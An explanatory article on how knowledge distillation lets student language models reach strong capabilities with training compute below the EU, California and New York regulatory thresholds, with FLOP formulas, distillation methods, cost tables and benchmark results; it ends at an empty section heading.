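# Distillation and compute thresholds: how models trained on a teacher's outputs can escape compute counts

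## Training compute, thresholds and distillation in brief

A compute threshold is an amount of training arithmetic above which the law presumes an AI model to be high-risk or places extra duties on its developer. The European Union, California and New York all have such thresholds. Distillation trains one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher, which is usually larger and stronger. The student can gain much of the teacher's ability with far less training arithmetic, and most rules don't count the teacher's training toward the student's total. Two models of similar ability can therefore fall on opposite sides of a threshold.

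Llama 3.1 405B and Gemma 3 27B, two language models that anyone can download, are such a pair. Meta released Llama 3.1 405B in July 2024 as its flagship. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) puts its training at 3.8 × 10^25 operations, almost four times the EU's main threshold of 10^25. Google DeepMind released Gemma 3 27B in March 2025 and trained every model in the Gemma 3 family by distillation, according to the *Gemma 3 Technical Report* (2025). The usual estimate for Gemma 3 27B's own training run is 2.3 × 10^24 operations, less than a quarter of the EU threshold and about a seventeenth of Llama's figure. Yet Gemma scored 1338 to Llama's 1269 on Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. On the standard Elo formula, that gap corresponds to winning about 60% of direct comparisons.

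Distillation does not account for all of that lead. Gemma 3 came eight months later, with a different architecture, different data and new methods for the later stages of training. Its score was preliminary, and votes on chat answers are a narrow measure of ability. The field is also progressing quickly. The *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026) reports that a model with a tenth of the parameters roughly matches Gemma 3 27B on standard tests. Even so, a regulator who looked only at each model's own training run would put the lower-rated model above the European threshold and the higher-rated one below it.

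### Counting operations

Training compute is the total number of operations a computer performs to train a model. It is usually measured in FLOP, or floating-point operations. Each is a single arithmetic operation, such as a multiplication, on numbers stored in a kind of scientific notation. FLOP is easy to confuse with FLOP per second, which measures a chip's speed. Pistillo, Van Arsdale and colleagues, in *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, a 2025 article from the Institute for Law & AI, compare FLOP to the distance a car has travelled and FLOP per second to its speed. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, give the example of Nvidia's A100 chip, which can perform 312 trillion operations per second, or 1.9 × 10^20 in a week. At that rate, a single chip would need nearly 4,000 years to train Llama 3.1 405B.

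For a large language model, two numbers are enough for a good estimate. Parameters are the numerical values inside the model that training adjusts. Tokens are the pieces into which developers cut text before feeding it to the model, each a word or part of a word. The rule is

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens.

The 6 has a simple origin. In a forward pass, one run of the model on an input, each parameter takes part in about one multiplication and one addition per token, which makes two operations. Training then works backwards through the model to find how each parameter should change, and this takes about four more. Llama 3.1 405B has 405 billion parameters, and Meta trained it on 15.6 trillion tokens:

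6 × (4.05 × 10^11) × (1.56 × 10^13) ≈ 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP,

which agrees with Meta's own figure. The estimate for Gemma 3 comes from the same multiplication, with 27 billion parameters and 14 trillion tokens.

Some models, called mixtures of experts, send each token through only part of the network. For these models, the rule uses only the active parameters, those that process a given token. One Gemma 4 model has 26 billion parameters but activates only 3.8 billion per token, so training it takes about as much compute as training an ordinary model of about 4 billion parameters on the same text.

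Even for a model trained without a teacher, the formula does not settle which operations count as training. Developers first pre-train a model on a very large body of text and then refine it in post-training, for example by fine-tuning it on chosen examples. Pistillo and colleagues point out that there is no agreed standard and that most estimates cover only the final pre-training run. Heim and Koessler recommended that regulators also count only that run. They argued that fine-tuning usually added about 1% to the pre-training figure and that developers repeat it too often for anyone to keep measuring it. That argument has become weaker as post-training has grown. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in computing for AI, wrote with researchers from Google DeepMind that the compute spent on reasoning training, a form of post-training, had been growing about tenfold every three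 to five months. Pre-training compute was growing four- to fivefold a year.

### Why lawmakers chose compute

Regulators want to know whether a model could do serious harm. Testing for this requires a finished model and is expensive, and developers can adjust a benchmark score without changing much else. Compute has practical advantages over both measures. Because a large training run costs millions of dollars, developers decide the model's size and the amount of data before it begins, and can estimate the compute in advance by multiplying the two. Duties can then apply during training, when, for example, a thief might steal the model.

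Outsiders can check the figure too. Companies that rent out computing power already record chip-hours for billing, so they could confirm how much a customer used without seeing the model's design or training data.

Compute also indicates how much a training run costs. Heim and Koessler estimated that chip rental cost about $7 million for a run of 10^25 operations and about $70 million for one of 10^26, excluding staff and earlier experiments. A threshold that high exempts universities and small companies at least for a time, but the exemption may not last, because they also cite evidence that the number of operations a dollar buys doubles roughly every two years.

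The most important and most disputed claim for compute is that it tracks capability. This claim rests on scaling laws, the empirical finding that a model's loss (the error in its predictions) falls in a regular way as developers use more compute to train it. Models with lower loss tend to do better on practical tasks, and more capable models can do more damage if someone misuses them or they malfunction. Heim and Koessler set out each link from compute to loss to capability to risk, but they concede that none is exact and call compute "a very crude proxy for risk".

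For that reason they recommend using thresholds only as an initial filter to pick out models that deserve a closer look. Evaluations of the model itself should then determine which precautions its developer must take. Pistillo and colleagues likewise call the threshold "a filter and a trigger for further scrutiny". A filter can tolerate mistakes, but some are more serious than others. The developer of a harmless model that gets flagged pays for an evaluation that turns up little, but if the filter misses a capable model, nobody may run the evaluation that would have exposed the error, unless the regulator has some other reason to look.

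Heim and Koessler also argue that compute is hard to game, because a developer who cuts training compute to stay below a threshold will end up with a weaker and so less risky model. They limit this argument to "a given model architecture and training algorithm". They allow for better algorithms, but treat them as gradual progress across the field rather than evasion. Distillation doesn't fit well with either a fixed algorithm or gradual progress, because a developer with access to a teacher can change the training method on the very next model and use less compute on the student for the same ability.

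### The thresholds now in force

Under the EU's AI Act, the European Commission generally treats a model trained with more than 10^23 FLOP as general-purpose if it can generate language, or images or video from text. The provider of such a model must document it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. Above 10^25 FLOP, the Act presumes that the model poses systemic risk, and the provider must notify the Commission, evaluate the model, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, set their thresholds at 10^26 operations and require developers, especially the largest, to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents.

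The lower European figure corresponds to a model of about a billion parameters trained on a large dataset. By the rule above, such a model would reach 10^23 after about 17 trillion tokens, slightly more than Meta used for Llama 3.1 405B. The American figure comes from President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023, which set the first compute threshold to take effect. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. The American threshold is high for openly released models. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (2026) describes Llama 3.1 405B as still the largest published open-source model by training compute, and it used less than two-fifths of 10^26.

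In Europe, the classification now has financial consequences. Stan (2026) reported in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that the Commission gained its enforcement powers on 2 August 2026, including the power to fine providers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million. Providers of models that were on the EU market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

### Teacher, student and the three computations

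Distillation takes two main forms. In the first, the student learns from the teacher's probabilities. A language model gives every possible next token a raw score, called a logit, and converts these scores into probabilities. Ordinary training text shows only which token came next, whereas the teacher's probabilities also show how plausible the alternatives were. The Gemma Team used this form to pre-train Gemma 3. For each token, it sampled 256 of the teacher's logits, from a vocabulary of about 262,000, and trained the student to match the teacher's probabilities for them.

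In the second form, the teacher writes text, such as worked solutions to problems, and the student trains on it much as it would on any other text. Such model-generated training data is called synthetic data. The difference matters in law because the EU's description of what to count mentions synthetic data generation but not distillation.

Developers have good commercial reasons to distil, regardless of how the law counts compute. A smaller model answers faster and costs less to run, which is how Epoch AI explains the spread of distillation among leading companies. Meta used Llama 3.1 405B as a teacher of sorts, to improve the smaller models in the same family during post-training.

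Epoch AI identifies three computations behind a distilled model: training the teacher, running the teacher to produce outputs, and training the student. Meta's Llama 4 models illustrate their relative size. *The Llama 4 herd* (2025) announced Llama 4 Maverick, a student with 17 billion active parameters, and previewed its teacher, Llama 4 Behemoth, which had 288 billion active parameters and was still in training. Meta put its overall data mixture at more than 30 trillion tokens. The table assumes that each model processed 30 trillion tokens and that Behemoth ran once over all of Maverick's training data. The true figures for each model may differ, so the table only illustrates scale.

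| Computation | Rule of thumb | Llama 4 illustration |
|---|---|---|
| Training the teacher | 6 × teacher's active parameters × its training tokens | 5.2 × 10^25 FLOP |
| Running the teacher to produce outputs | 2 × teacher's active parameters × tokens processed | 1.7 × 10^25 FLOP |
| Training the student | 6 × student's active parameters × its training tokens | 3.1 × 10^24 FLOP |

On these assumptions, the student's own run is well below the European threshold of 10^25. Adding the teacher's forward passes brings the total to 2.0 × 10^25, above that threshold. Adding the teacher's training as well brings it to 7.2 × 10^25, still below the American threshold.

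The first two computations sometimes overlap. Meta produced most of the training targets for Maverick, the student, while it was pre-training Behemoth, the teacher, a method it calls codistillation. Training Behemoth required those forward passes anyway, so Meta ran additional passes only for new data that it added to Maverick's training. One could assign the shared operations to the teacher, to the student or partly to each, and the rule of thumb doesn't specify which.

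*Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025) describes a developer who trains a teacher above the compute threshold, never releases it, and sells only a student that falls below the threshold. The success of this approach would depend heavily on whether regulators check for unreleased models.

The legal dispute is over which of the three computations belong in the student's count. Epoch AI observes that current policies typically include only the last. The original reasons for choosing compute conflict when a teacher is involved. The case for including the teacher is strong if the count is meant to track capability, because the teacher's training largely determines what the student can learn. It is weaker if the count is meant to track a developer's resources, because a small company may train its student on a model that another company spent tens of millions of dollars to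 build. Developers can work out a compute count in advance and outsiders can check it, but both may become impossible once the count includes another company's training run.

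## How a student is trained and what each step costs

The amount of computation a teacher adds to a student depends on the teacher's task, which may be to score every token of a training text trillions of tokens long or to write a modest set of worked solutions. The methods also differ in the access to the teacher they require, from its weights (its parameters) to only the text that any paying customer receives.

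### Matching the teacher's probabilities

Three Google researchers, Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015), gave the classic account of the method in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*. They wanted to transfer the accuracy of a very large model, or of many models averaged together, to one small enough to serve to many users. They started from the fact that the probabilities a trained model gives to wrong answers are informative. An image classifier may give a picture of a BMW only a tiny chance of being a garbage truck, but that is still many times higher than its chance of being a carrot. A student trained on these probabilities learns which things resemble each other as well as which answer is right.

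In a language model the possible answers are the possible next tokens. The developer runs teacher and student on the same stretch of text, and at each position a function called the softmax turns each model's logits z into probabilities:

p_a = exp(z_a / τ) / Σ_b exp(z_b / τ)

Here a is a particular token, the sum runs over the whole vocabulary, and τ is the temperature, normally 1. A higher temperature flattens the distribution. For example, logits of 4, 2 and 0 become probabilities of about 87%, 12% and 2% at a temperature of 1, and about 67%, 24% and 9% at a temperature of 2.

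Write p for the teacher's probabilities and q for the student's, both at the same temperature. The distillation loss for one position is then

L = −τ² × Σ_a p_a × log q_a

Training changes the student's parameters to lower this number and leaves the teacher's alone. The sum is a cross-entropy, and it splits into two parts:

−Σ_a p_a × log q_a = KL(p‖q) + H(p), where KL(p‖q) = Σ_a p_a × log(p_a / q_a)

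The first part, the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, is zero when the two distributions match and grows when the student assigns low probability to tokens to which the teacher assigns high probability. The second part, H(p), measures the uncertainty in the teacher's distribution. It doesn't depend on the student, so lowering the loss lowers the divergence by the same amount.

Developers can mix this loss with the ordinary one, which rewards the student only for predicting the actual next token. Hinton and colleagues got their best results with a considerably lower weight on the ordinary loss. The factor τ² keeps the balance between the two steady as the temperature rises, because the corrections from the softened probabilities shrink by about that factor. For language models, *Distillation Scaling Laws* (Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues, 2025), a large study at Apple, found that a temperature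 of 1 gave the best students and that dropping the ordinary loss did about as well as the best mixture.

The teacher's distribution carries more information per token than a single correct answer does. Suppose the training text reads "She boiled the kettle and made some coffee", and for the last word the teacher gives "tea" 60%, "coffee" 30% and "soup" 10%. At a temperature of 1, training pushes each of the student's logits in proportion to the target probability minus the student's own. If the student's probabilities already match the teacher's, ordinary training still pushes "coffee" up by 0.7 and "tea" down by 0.6, because its target is 100% "coffee". Texts that continue with "tea" push the other way, and these pushes average out only over many similar sentences. With the teacher's probabilities as the target, there is no push, because the student already matches them.

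Hinton and colleagues wrote that soft targets can provide "much more information per training case", with less random variation from one case to the next, if the distribution has high entropy, meaning that the teacher spreads its probability around. A teacher that puts 99.9% on one token supplies little more than the token itself. The same problem arises with handwritten digits. The teacher may give one image of a 2 a one-in-a-million chance of being a 3 and a one-in-a-billion chance of being a 7, and another image of a 2 the reverse. The ratios between these probabilities are informative, but at a temperature of 1 the probabilities are far too small to affect the loss, so the researchers raised the temperature. Running text is much less predictable than a digit's label, which may be why language models do well without this step.

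The researchers also used digits for their first test. A large network made 67 errors on the test images, and a smaller one made 146 after ordinary training. When the smaller network also had to match the large one's probabilities at a temperature of 20, it made 74. The researchers then removed every 3 from a student's training images. The student missed 133 of the 1,010 images of 3s in the test set. After the researchers raised its built-in tendency to answer "3" by an amount chosen to minimise test errors, it recognised 98.6% of them. The student had learned about 3s from the small probabilities that the teacher gave to "3" on images of other digits, so a list of its training images would not have revealed that it could recognise 3s.

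Storing the full distribution at two bytes a score, for a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens and a training text of 15 trillion tokens, would take 3 exabytes, or 3 million terabytes. Developers therefore keep only part of it. The *PLaMo 2 Technical Report* (2025), on a language model with a vocabulary of that size, describes keeping the teacher's 128 highest logits per token, which reduced accuracy only slightly in preliminary experiments. The *Gemma 3 Technical Report* describes sampling 256 logits per token in proportion to the teacher's probabilities, setting the probabilities of all other tokens to zero and rescaling those of the sampled tokens to sum to one. These methods save memory but hardly any computation, because the teacher still has to run through all its layers to produce the scores.

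A developer can also run the teacher alongside the student and store nothing, but then the teacher must process the text every time the student trains on it. Computing the scores in advance avoids this repetition. *Is Knowledge Distillation Actually Greener?* (2026) points out that this moves part of the computation to an earlier stage, and that the teacher must still process the whole text.

All of these versions require the teacher's logits on text the developer chooses. In practice, the developer usually needs the teacher's weights or the cooperation of the company that holds them. The basic form of the loss also compares the two models token by token, so both must split text into the same tokens.

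### Training on text the teacher wrote

Kim and Rush (2016), in *Sequence-Level Knowledge Distillation*, proposed a version for machine translation that doesn't require giving the student the teacher's probabilities. They trained a teacher, used it to translate the sentences in the training set, and trained the student on those translations with the ordinary loss. To find translations with a high overall probability under the teacher, they used beam search, which carries several candidate translations forward at once and keeps the best. The computation required rises with the number of candidates, and *Is Knowledge Distillation Actually Greener?* warns that generating the translations can dominate the computation spent on distillation.

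With today's chat and reasoning models, developers more often sample the teacher's answers. They collect prompts, have the teacher answer each one or more times, may discard answers that fail a check, and fine-tune the student on the rest. Thinking Machines Lab's *On-Policy Distillation*, an article by an AI company that sells model training as a service, describes a typical case. The company fine-tuned Qwen3-8B-Base, an open model with 8 billion parameters, on 400,000 prompts from a public dataset, with answers written by a 32-billion-parameter reasoning model.

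Over enough samples, this teaches the student the same distribution as the logits would. In the kettle example, a teacher that writes the continuation a thousand times will write "tea" about 600 times. Each sample shows the student only one token, so it needs more samples than it would with logits. Discarding bad answers trains the student to imitate the teacher at its best instead of on average.

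The student's developer needs only the teacher's text, which anyone who can use the teacher can get. The two models may split text into different tokens, because the student processes the text with its own vocabulary. *Training Compute Thresholds – Key Considerations for the EU AI Act* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, distinguishes distillation from synthetic data by the developer's access to the teacher. It describes distillation as typically involving direct access to logits or to the teacher's internal representations. Under this definition, training on teacher-written text counts as using synthetic data, although many researchers call both methods distillation.

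### Letting the student write and the teacher score

A student trained only on the teacher's text is never trained on text containing its own mistakes. If it makes an early error that the teacher would not make, it has to continue a text unlike any it trained on, and further errors follow. *On-policy Distillation of Language Models* (Agarwal, Vieillard and colleagues, 2023) addresses this mismatch by training the student on text it generates itself, with feedback from the teacher. "On-policy" is a term from reinforcement learning, a family of methods in which a model learns from scores on its own attempts. Thinking Machines Lab compares ordinary distillation to watching a chess grandmaster play, and the on-policy version to having a teacher grade each of your own moves.

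One round has four steps. The student writes an answer to a prompt and records the probability q(x) that it gave to each token x it chose. The teacher reads the answer in a single forward pass and returns the probability p(x) that it would have given to the same token. The developer computes a penalty for each token,

penalty = log q(x) − log p(x),

and then updates the student so that heavily penalised tokens become less likely. With the improved student, the round begins again.

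The penalty averaged over the student's own outputs equals KL(q‖p), called the reverse KL because the two distributions have swapped places. The swap changes what the student learns when it is too small to copy everything. Under KL(p‖q), the student must give some probability to everything the teacher might write, and as a result it may produce text the teacher never would. The reverse KL penalises the student for writing text to which the teacher gives low probability, so the student can learn one good way of answering and ignore the others. Agarwal and colleagues tested both versions and blends of the two. They found that the best choice depends on the task and that the reverse KL gives less varied answers.

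In an example from Thinking Machines Lab, a small student model is asked how many ice cubes remain in a hot frying pan. It treats the trick question as pure arithmetic, ignoring that ice melts. The larger teacher model gives its heaviest penalties to the tokens that begin each error in the reasoning. It hardly penalises the wrong final answer, because that answer is predictable from the preceding text. Reinforcement learning that graded only the final answer would have marked it wrong without showing where the reasoning failed.

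Developers can get more than one number per token from the teacher. *Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* (2026) distinguishes scoring only the token the student wrote, scoring a short list of likely tokens, and comparing the whole vocabulary. Scoring only the student's token is the lightest and most common option, and its random error averages out. *Why On-Policy Distillation Sometimes Fails* (2026) describes using a short list of the student's 16 most likely tokens.

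For the single-token version, the developer needs the teacher's probability for each token of the student's text. A hosted model that returns only its own writing can't supply this, but the developer doesn't need the teacher's weights or full set of logits. A shared vocabulary matters here too, and *Breaking the Tokenizer Barrier* (2026) attempts to extend the method to models from different families. The student must also write passably before the teacher's feedback is useful. Agarwal and colleagues therefore started from students that had already been fine-tuned, and Thinking Machines Lab started from the student it had trained on the 400,000 prompts. On-policy distillation usually follows other training and doesn't replace pre-training.

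### Pruning the teacher before distilling

The methods so far train the student on the teacher's outputs. A developer who has the teacher's weights can also build the student from them. In *Compact Language Models via Pruning and Knowledge Distillation*, Muralidharan, Sreenivas and colleagues at Nvidia (2024) ran a 15-billion-parameter model on 1,024 sample texts and recorded how strongly each of its internal parts responded. They then removed the least active parts and retrained what remained to match the original model's logits.

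Most of the student's advantage comes from the weights it keeps from the original model. The researchers cut the model down to about 8 billion parameters and retrained it on only 1.8 billion tokens. Its loss on ordinary text fell to between 2.05 and 2.16, depending on which parts they cut. When a model of the same shape started from random weights and got the same training, its loss fell only to 3.95.

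The finished 8-billion-parameter student trained on 94 billion tokens, while an earlier Nvidia model of similar size trained from scratch on 3.8 trillion. By the rule of thumb, the student's own run took about 4.7 × 10^21 operations and the earlier model's took about 1.9 × 10^23. However, training the student's 15-billion-parameter parent had already taken about 7.5 × 10^23. Because someone still has to train the largest model, the saving across a whole family is modest, and Muralidharan and colleagues put it at a factor of 1.8 for models of 15, 8 and 4 billion parameters.

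Developers now repeat pruning and distillation to make successively smaller models. *Ministral 3* (2026) describes how the French company Mistral AI cut a 24-billion-parameter model to 14 billion parameters and distilled it, then repeated both steps to reach 8 billion and again to reach 3 billion. The original model was the teacher throughout pre-training. Each student trained on 1 to 3 trillion tokens, while comparable models trained from scratch had used 15 or 36 trillion. Nvidia's base model in *NVIDIA Nemotron Nano 2* (2025) needed only about 480 billion tokens for distillation after pruning.

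Pruning requires more access than any other method here, because the developer needs the parent model's weights in order to remove some of them. It is also harder to separate the student's training from the parent's. Mistral AI says its whole chain can be viewed as continued pre-training of the parent, with pruning along the way, which would make the parent's training an earlier part of the student's.

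### The cost formulas

Let N_T and N_S be the active parameters of the teacher and the student, and D the number of tokens on which the student trains with the teacher's help. If the teacher processes each of those tokens once, the rules of thumb for the two costs become

student training ≈ 6 × N_S × D

teacher forward passes ≈ 2 × N_T × D

Dividing the second line by the first gives the ratio of teacher cost to student cost:

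N_T / (3 × N_S)

D cancels, so the ratio depends only on the sizes of the two models. Running a teacher three times the student's size takes as much compute as training the student, and running a larger one takes more. The ratio is about 0.6 for Mistral AI's 14-billion-parameter student and 24-billion-parameter teacher, and 5.6 for Meta's Llama 4 Maverick and its teacher, Behemoth.

| Method | Access the developer needs | Teacher operations |
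|---|---|---|
| Matching probabilities | Logits on chosen text | 2 × N_T × tokens of training text |
| Teacher-written text | Text only | 2 × N_T × tokens generated, including discarded ones |
| On-policy distillation | Probabilities for the student's text | 2 × N_T × tokens the student writes |
| Pruning, then distilling | Weights | 2 × N_T × tokens of retraining text, plus a small trial run |

On-policy distillation takes additional compute because the student must write its answers before it trains on them. This adds 2 × N_S operations per token, so the ratio of teacher compute to student compute becomes N_T / (4 × N_S). For a teacher of 32 billion parameters and a student of 8 billion, the ratio is 1. Thinking Machines Lab's accounting for such a pair is close to this, with 8.4 × 10^19 operations for the teacher and 8.2 × 10^19 for the student. (The company ran a smaller teacher but calculated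 compute for the larger one for comparison.) The formula fits the earlier training on teacher-written text less well. The company's figures give a ratio of 2.2, while the formula for that stage gives 1.3. The company cautions that the relative compute needed for training, writing and scoring varies a good deal with the implementation.

Other checks suggest that the rule of thumb is accurate enough for large models. Erben and colleagues found that it differed by about 6% from a detailed calculation for Llama 3.1 405B, mostly because of operations whose number grows with the length of the text. Busbridge and colleagues had to correct the forward-pass figure of 2 × N for their experiments, because those operations make up a larger share of the computation in small models that read long texts.

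Training runs with the same number of operations can take different amounts of chip time. A teacher can process all the tokens of a finished text in parallel when scoring it, but it must generate new text one token at a time, which uses the chips less efficiently. Thinking Machines Lab estimated that its on-policy run reduced operations by a factor of 9, and chip-hours by a factor closer to 18, compared with fine-tuning on more teacher-written text.

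Whether to include the teacher's costs at all is a separate matter, and Busbridge and colleagues build that choice into their formula. With D_T for the number of tokens on which the teacher trained, and the simple figure of 2 × N for a forward pass, it reads

total ≈ 6 × N_S × D + a × (2 × N_T × D) + b × (6 × N_T × D_T)

The weights a and b lie between 0 and 1. Setting both to 0 leaves out the teacher's compute. Setting a to 1 and b to 0 fits a developer who already has a teacher and only needs compute to run it. Setting a to 0 and b to 1 fits a developer who trains a teacher and stores its scores for reuse by so many students that each one's share of the scoring compute is negligible. Setting both to 1 counts all the compute for training and running the teacher toward a single student. Busbridge and colleagues wanted to know when distillation is worth the compute, but the same weights can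 describe what a legal count may include or leave out.

### A worked example

Take a teacher with 400 billion parameters trained on 50 trillion tokens, and a student with 30 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion. The models are invented, but their sizes are realistic. Both use all their parameters for every token. Their training costs are

teacher: 6 × (4 × 10^11) × (5 × 10^13) = 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP

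student: 6 × (3 × 10^10) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 2.7 × 10^24 FLOP

Suppose first that the developer pre-trains the student by matching probabilities, as with Gemma 3, and has the teacher score every token once. The forward passes cost

2 × (4 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP

This is 4.4 times the compute used to train the student, as expected from the ratio, and a tenth of the compute used to train the teacher. If the developer stores the scores, a second student with the same vocabulary can train on the same text without the developer having to repeat the teacher's 1.2 × 10^25 operations.

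Now suppose that the developer pre-trains the same student on ordinary text, with no teacher, and afterwards fine-tunes it on 10 billion tokens that the teacher wrote. The pre-training still costs 2.7 × 10^24. Generating the text costs

2 × (4 × 10^11) × 10^10 = 8 × 10^21 FLOP

and fine-tuning the student on it costs

6 × (3 × 10^10) × 10^10 = 1.8 × 10^21 FLOP

If the developer keeps one sample in ten, the teacher must generate 100 billion tokens to yield 10 billion, and the compute for generation rises to 8 × 10^22 FLOP. Fine-tuning takes the same compute as before, since the student is not trained on the discarded samples.

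| Computation | Teacher scores all pre-training text | Teacher writes 10 billion tokens for fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Training the teacher | 1.2 × 10^26 | 1.2 × 10^26 |
| Running the teacher | 1.2 × 10^25 | 8 × 10^21 (8 × 10^22 with discards) |
| Pre-training the student | 2.7 × 10^24 | 2.7 × 10^24 |
| Fine-tuning the student on teacher text | none | 1.8 × 10^21 |

The same teacher takes 1,500 times as much compute to run in the first case as in the second, or 150 times as much if the developer in the second case discards nine samples in ten. In the first case, the teacher's forward passes take far more compute than training the student. In the second, they add 0.3% to the student's pre-training compute, or 3% with discards. Both figures are smaller than the error in most estimates of training compute. The two students would not be equally capable, and experiments would have to measure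 how much each gains from its teacher. But the compute used to run a teacher is a poor guide to its influence, because it depends only on the teacher's size and the number of tokens it processes, not on how capable the teacher is.

Some models fall between these cases because their developers also use generated text in pre-training. If the teacher in the example generated a trillion tokens for pre-training, this would take 8 × 10^23 operations, about 30% of the student's pre-training compute. For Microsoft's phi-4, Epoch AI estimates that generating the synthetic data, with OpenAI's GPT-4o as the stronger model, took about 25% as much compute as pre-training, and it considers this a relatively extreme case.

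## How much capability a student gains for its compute

Researchers measure the gain from a teacher in two ways. They can give a distilled student and a model trained without a teacher the same compute and compare their abilities, or train both to the same ability and compare the compute used. Either way, the result depends heavily on whether they count the teacher's training compute as part of the student's.

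### Pre-training with a teacher

Busbridge and colleagues ran a large controlled test of distillation in pre-training. They trained teachers and students of 143 million to 12.6 billion parameters on up to 512 billion tokens of English web text, and measured each model's loss on held-out text. In one set of runs, six teachers each trained students of several sizes. In another, they held the student fixed and traded the teacher's size against its training data. The student's result depended only on the teacher's loss, so a small teacher trained for a long time was as useful as a large one trained briefly if both predicted text equally well.

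From these runs they fitted a formula for the student's loss, L_S:

L_S = L_T + M × (A / N_S^α + B / D^β)^γ

M = L_T^(−c) × (1 + (L_T / (d × L_0))^(1/f))^(−g × f)

L_T is the teacher's loss, N_S the student's parameters and D the tokens it trains on. L_0 is the loss the same student would reach on the same number of tokens without a teacher. The other letters are positive constants that the researchers fitted to the data. The bracket in the first line shrinks as the student grows or trains for longer, so a student with unlimited resources would match its teacher. A better teacher lowers L_T but raises M, because its predictions are harder to imitate. Once the teacher is good enough, the rise in M outweighs the fall in L_T and the student gets worse, which researchers call the capacity gap. The formula predicted losses to within about 1%, even for models stronger than those used to fit it.

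When the researchers did not count the teacher's compute, distillation gave a student a lower loss than ordinary pre-training with the same compute, but only up to a certain amount of student compute. Beyond that, ordinary pre-training did as well or better, because a student that only imitates is limited by its teacher. Larger students reach this crossover at a higher amount of compute, so they have more to gain from distillation.

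When the budget also had to cover the teacher's training, however, the best distilled student always had a higher loss than a model of the same size that used the whole budget for ordinary pre-training. Busbridge and colleagues think this should be expected, since otherwise training a teacher first would be a better way to reach the same goal than training the model directly. They advise a developer who wants one model and has no teacher to skip distillation. Distillation can still be worthwhile if the developer will use the teacher to train a family of students or to serve customers.

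In pre-training, then, a single student's apparent saving is compute that someone has already spent on the teacher. For students above about 10 billion parameters and total budgets above 10^25 operations, the recommended split under the fitted law is about equal between training the teacher, running it and training the student. Counting only the student's own run would then leave out about two thirds of the total. This is a long extrapolation, because training the study's largest model on its longest training text would take only about 4 × 10^22 operations.

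A developer whose compute budget must cover both teacher and student should also choose a teacher only slightly larger than the student, because a large one takes a lot of compute to run. Meta's Behemoth has 17 times the active parameters of its student Maverick. Such a large teacher is easier to explain if the company has other uses for it.

Loss on familiar text may understate what a teacher contributes. In *Strong Teacher Not Needed?*, Lu and Liu (2026) found that distillation in pre-training improved results on unfamiliar text and practical tasks more readily than fit to the training data. With a suitable mix of the distillation loss and the ordinary training loss, even small and undertrained teachers helped larger students. Making the teacher stronger, with more parameters or more training, could stop helping or start to hurt.

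Older figures look more dramatic because they leave out the compute used to train the teacher. Epoch AI cites DistilBERT, an early compressed version of Google's language model BERT, which kept 97% of BERT's capabilities with 3% of its training compute. That 3% covers only DistilBERT's own training, which required BERT to be trained first.

### Learning from a reasoning model's worked solutions

Students have made their largest jumps in test scores after pre-training, by imitating reasoning models, which write out long chains of working before they answer. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes how the Chinese company DeepSeek trained such a model, R1, largely by reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. The company then fine-tuned six open models, of 1.5 to 70 billion parameters, on 800,000 examples generated with R1. These students went through the examples two or three times and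 had no reinforcement learning.

DeepSeek also tested whether the teacher was necessary. It trained Qwen2.5-32B, an open model from the Chinese company Alibaba, with more than 10,000 steps of reinforcement learning on maths, code and science problems. One of the six students had the same base model, so the two models are directly comparable.

In *s1*, Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025) asked how few training examples a student needs. They collected 59,029 questions, had one of Google's Gemini reasoning models write solutions, and selected 1,000 examples for difficulty, diversity and quality. Fine-tuning the chat version of Qwen2.5-32B on these took 26 minutes on 16 Nvidia H100 chips.

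The table shows percentages of correct answers. AIME is an American school mathematics competition with 30 problems a year, MATH-500 is a set of 500 competition problems, and GPQA Diamond has 198 doctoral-level questions in biology, chemistry and physics.

| Model | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B, ordinary chat version | 26.7 | 84.0 | 49.0 |
| Qwen2.5-32B after reinforcement learning, no teacher | 47.0 | 91.6 | 55.0 |
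| Qwen2.5-32B after 1,000 Gemini examples | 50.0 | 92.6 | 56.6 |
| Qwen2.5-32B after 800,000 R1 examples | 72.6 | 94.3 | 62.1 |
| R1, the teacher of the row above | 79.8 | 97.3 | 71.5 |

R1's student beat the model trained by reinforcement learning on every test and probably used less compute. The reinforcement learning model had to write and train on more than 5 million answers, at 32 questions per step and 16 answers per question. The student trained on at most 2.4 million answers, counting repeats, and wrote none of them. If the answers were equally long, reinforcement learning used roughly three to four times the student's compute, by the rules of thumb. DeepSeek concluded that small models relying on reinforcement learning need enormous computing power and may still not match distillation.

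This leaves out the compute used to train the teacher. DeepSeek reports using 147,000 chip-hours to post-train R1 and an earlier version, not counting the pre-training of their shared base model. Only about 5,000 of those hours went into creating fine-tuning data, so once R1 existed, generating text with it took little compute.

The result from 1,000 examples is more surprising, although the difference between 47.0 and 50.0 on AIME is a single problem. When Muennighoff and colleagues instead chose 1,000 examples at random, or only for length or for diversity, the AIME score was about 30 points lower on average. Training on all 59,000 did not substantially improve on the original 1,000. An automatic grader judged only 53.6% of the solutions in that set to be correct, and the researchers allowed the wrong ones because they wanted to capture the reasoning process.

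They raised the AIME score further, from 15 problems to 17, without more training. Whenever the model was about to stop reasoning, they added the word "Wait" to its text, which often led it to check its work. This uses extra compute for each answer, which counts of training compute don't include.

*LIMO* (2025) reports a similar result, 57.1% on AIME after training on 817 examples. It suggests that a few hundred examples can be enough if the model already learned the relevant mathematics in pre-training and only needs to be shown how to use it in extended reasoning. On this account, the examples add little knowledge themselves but bring out an ability that came from the compute the base model's developer spent on pre-training.

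### On-policy distillation and reinforcement learning

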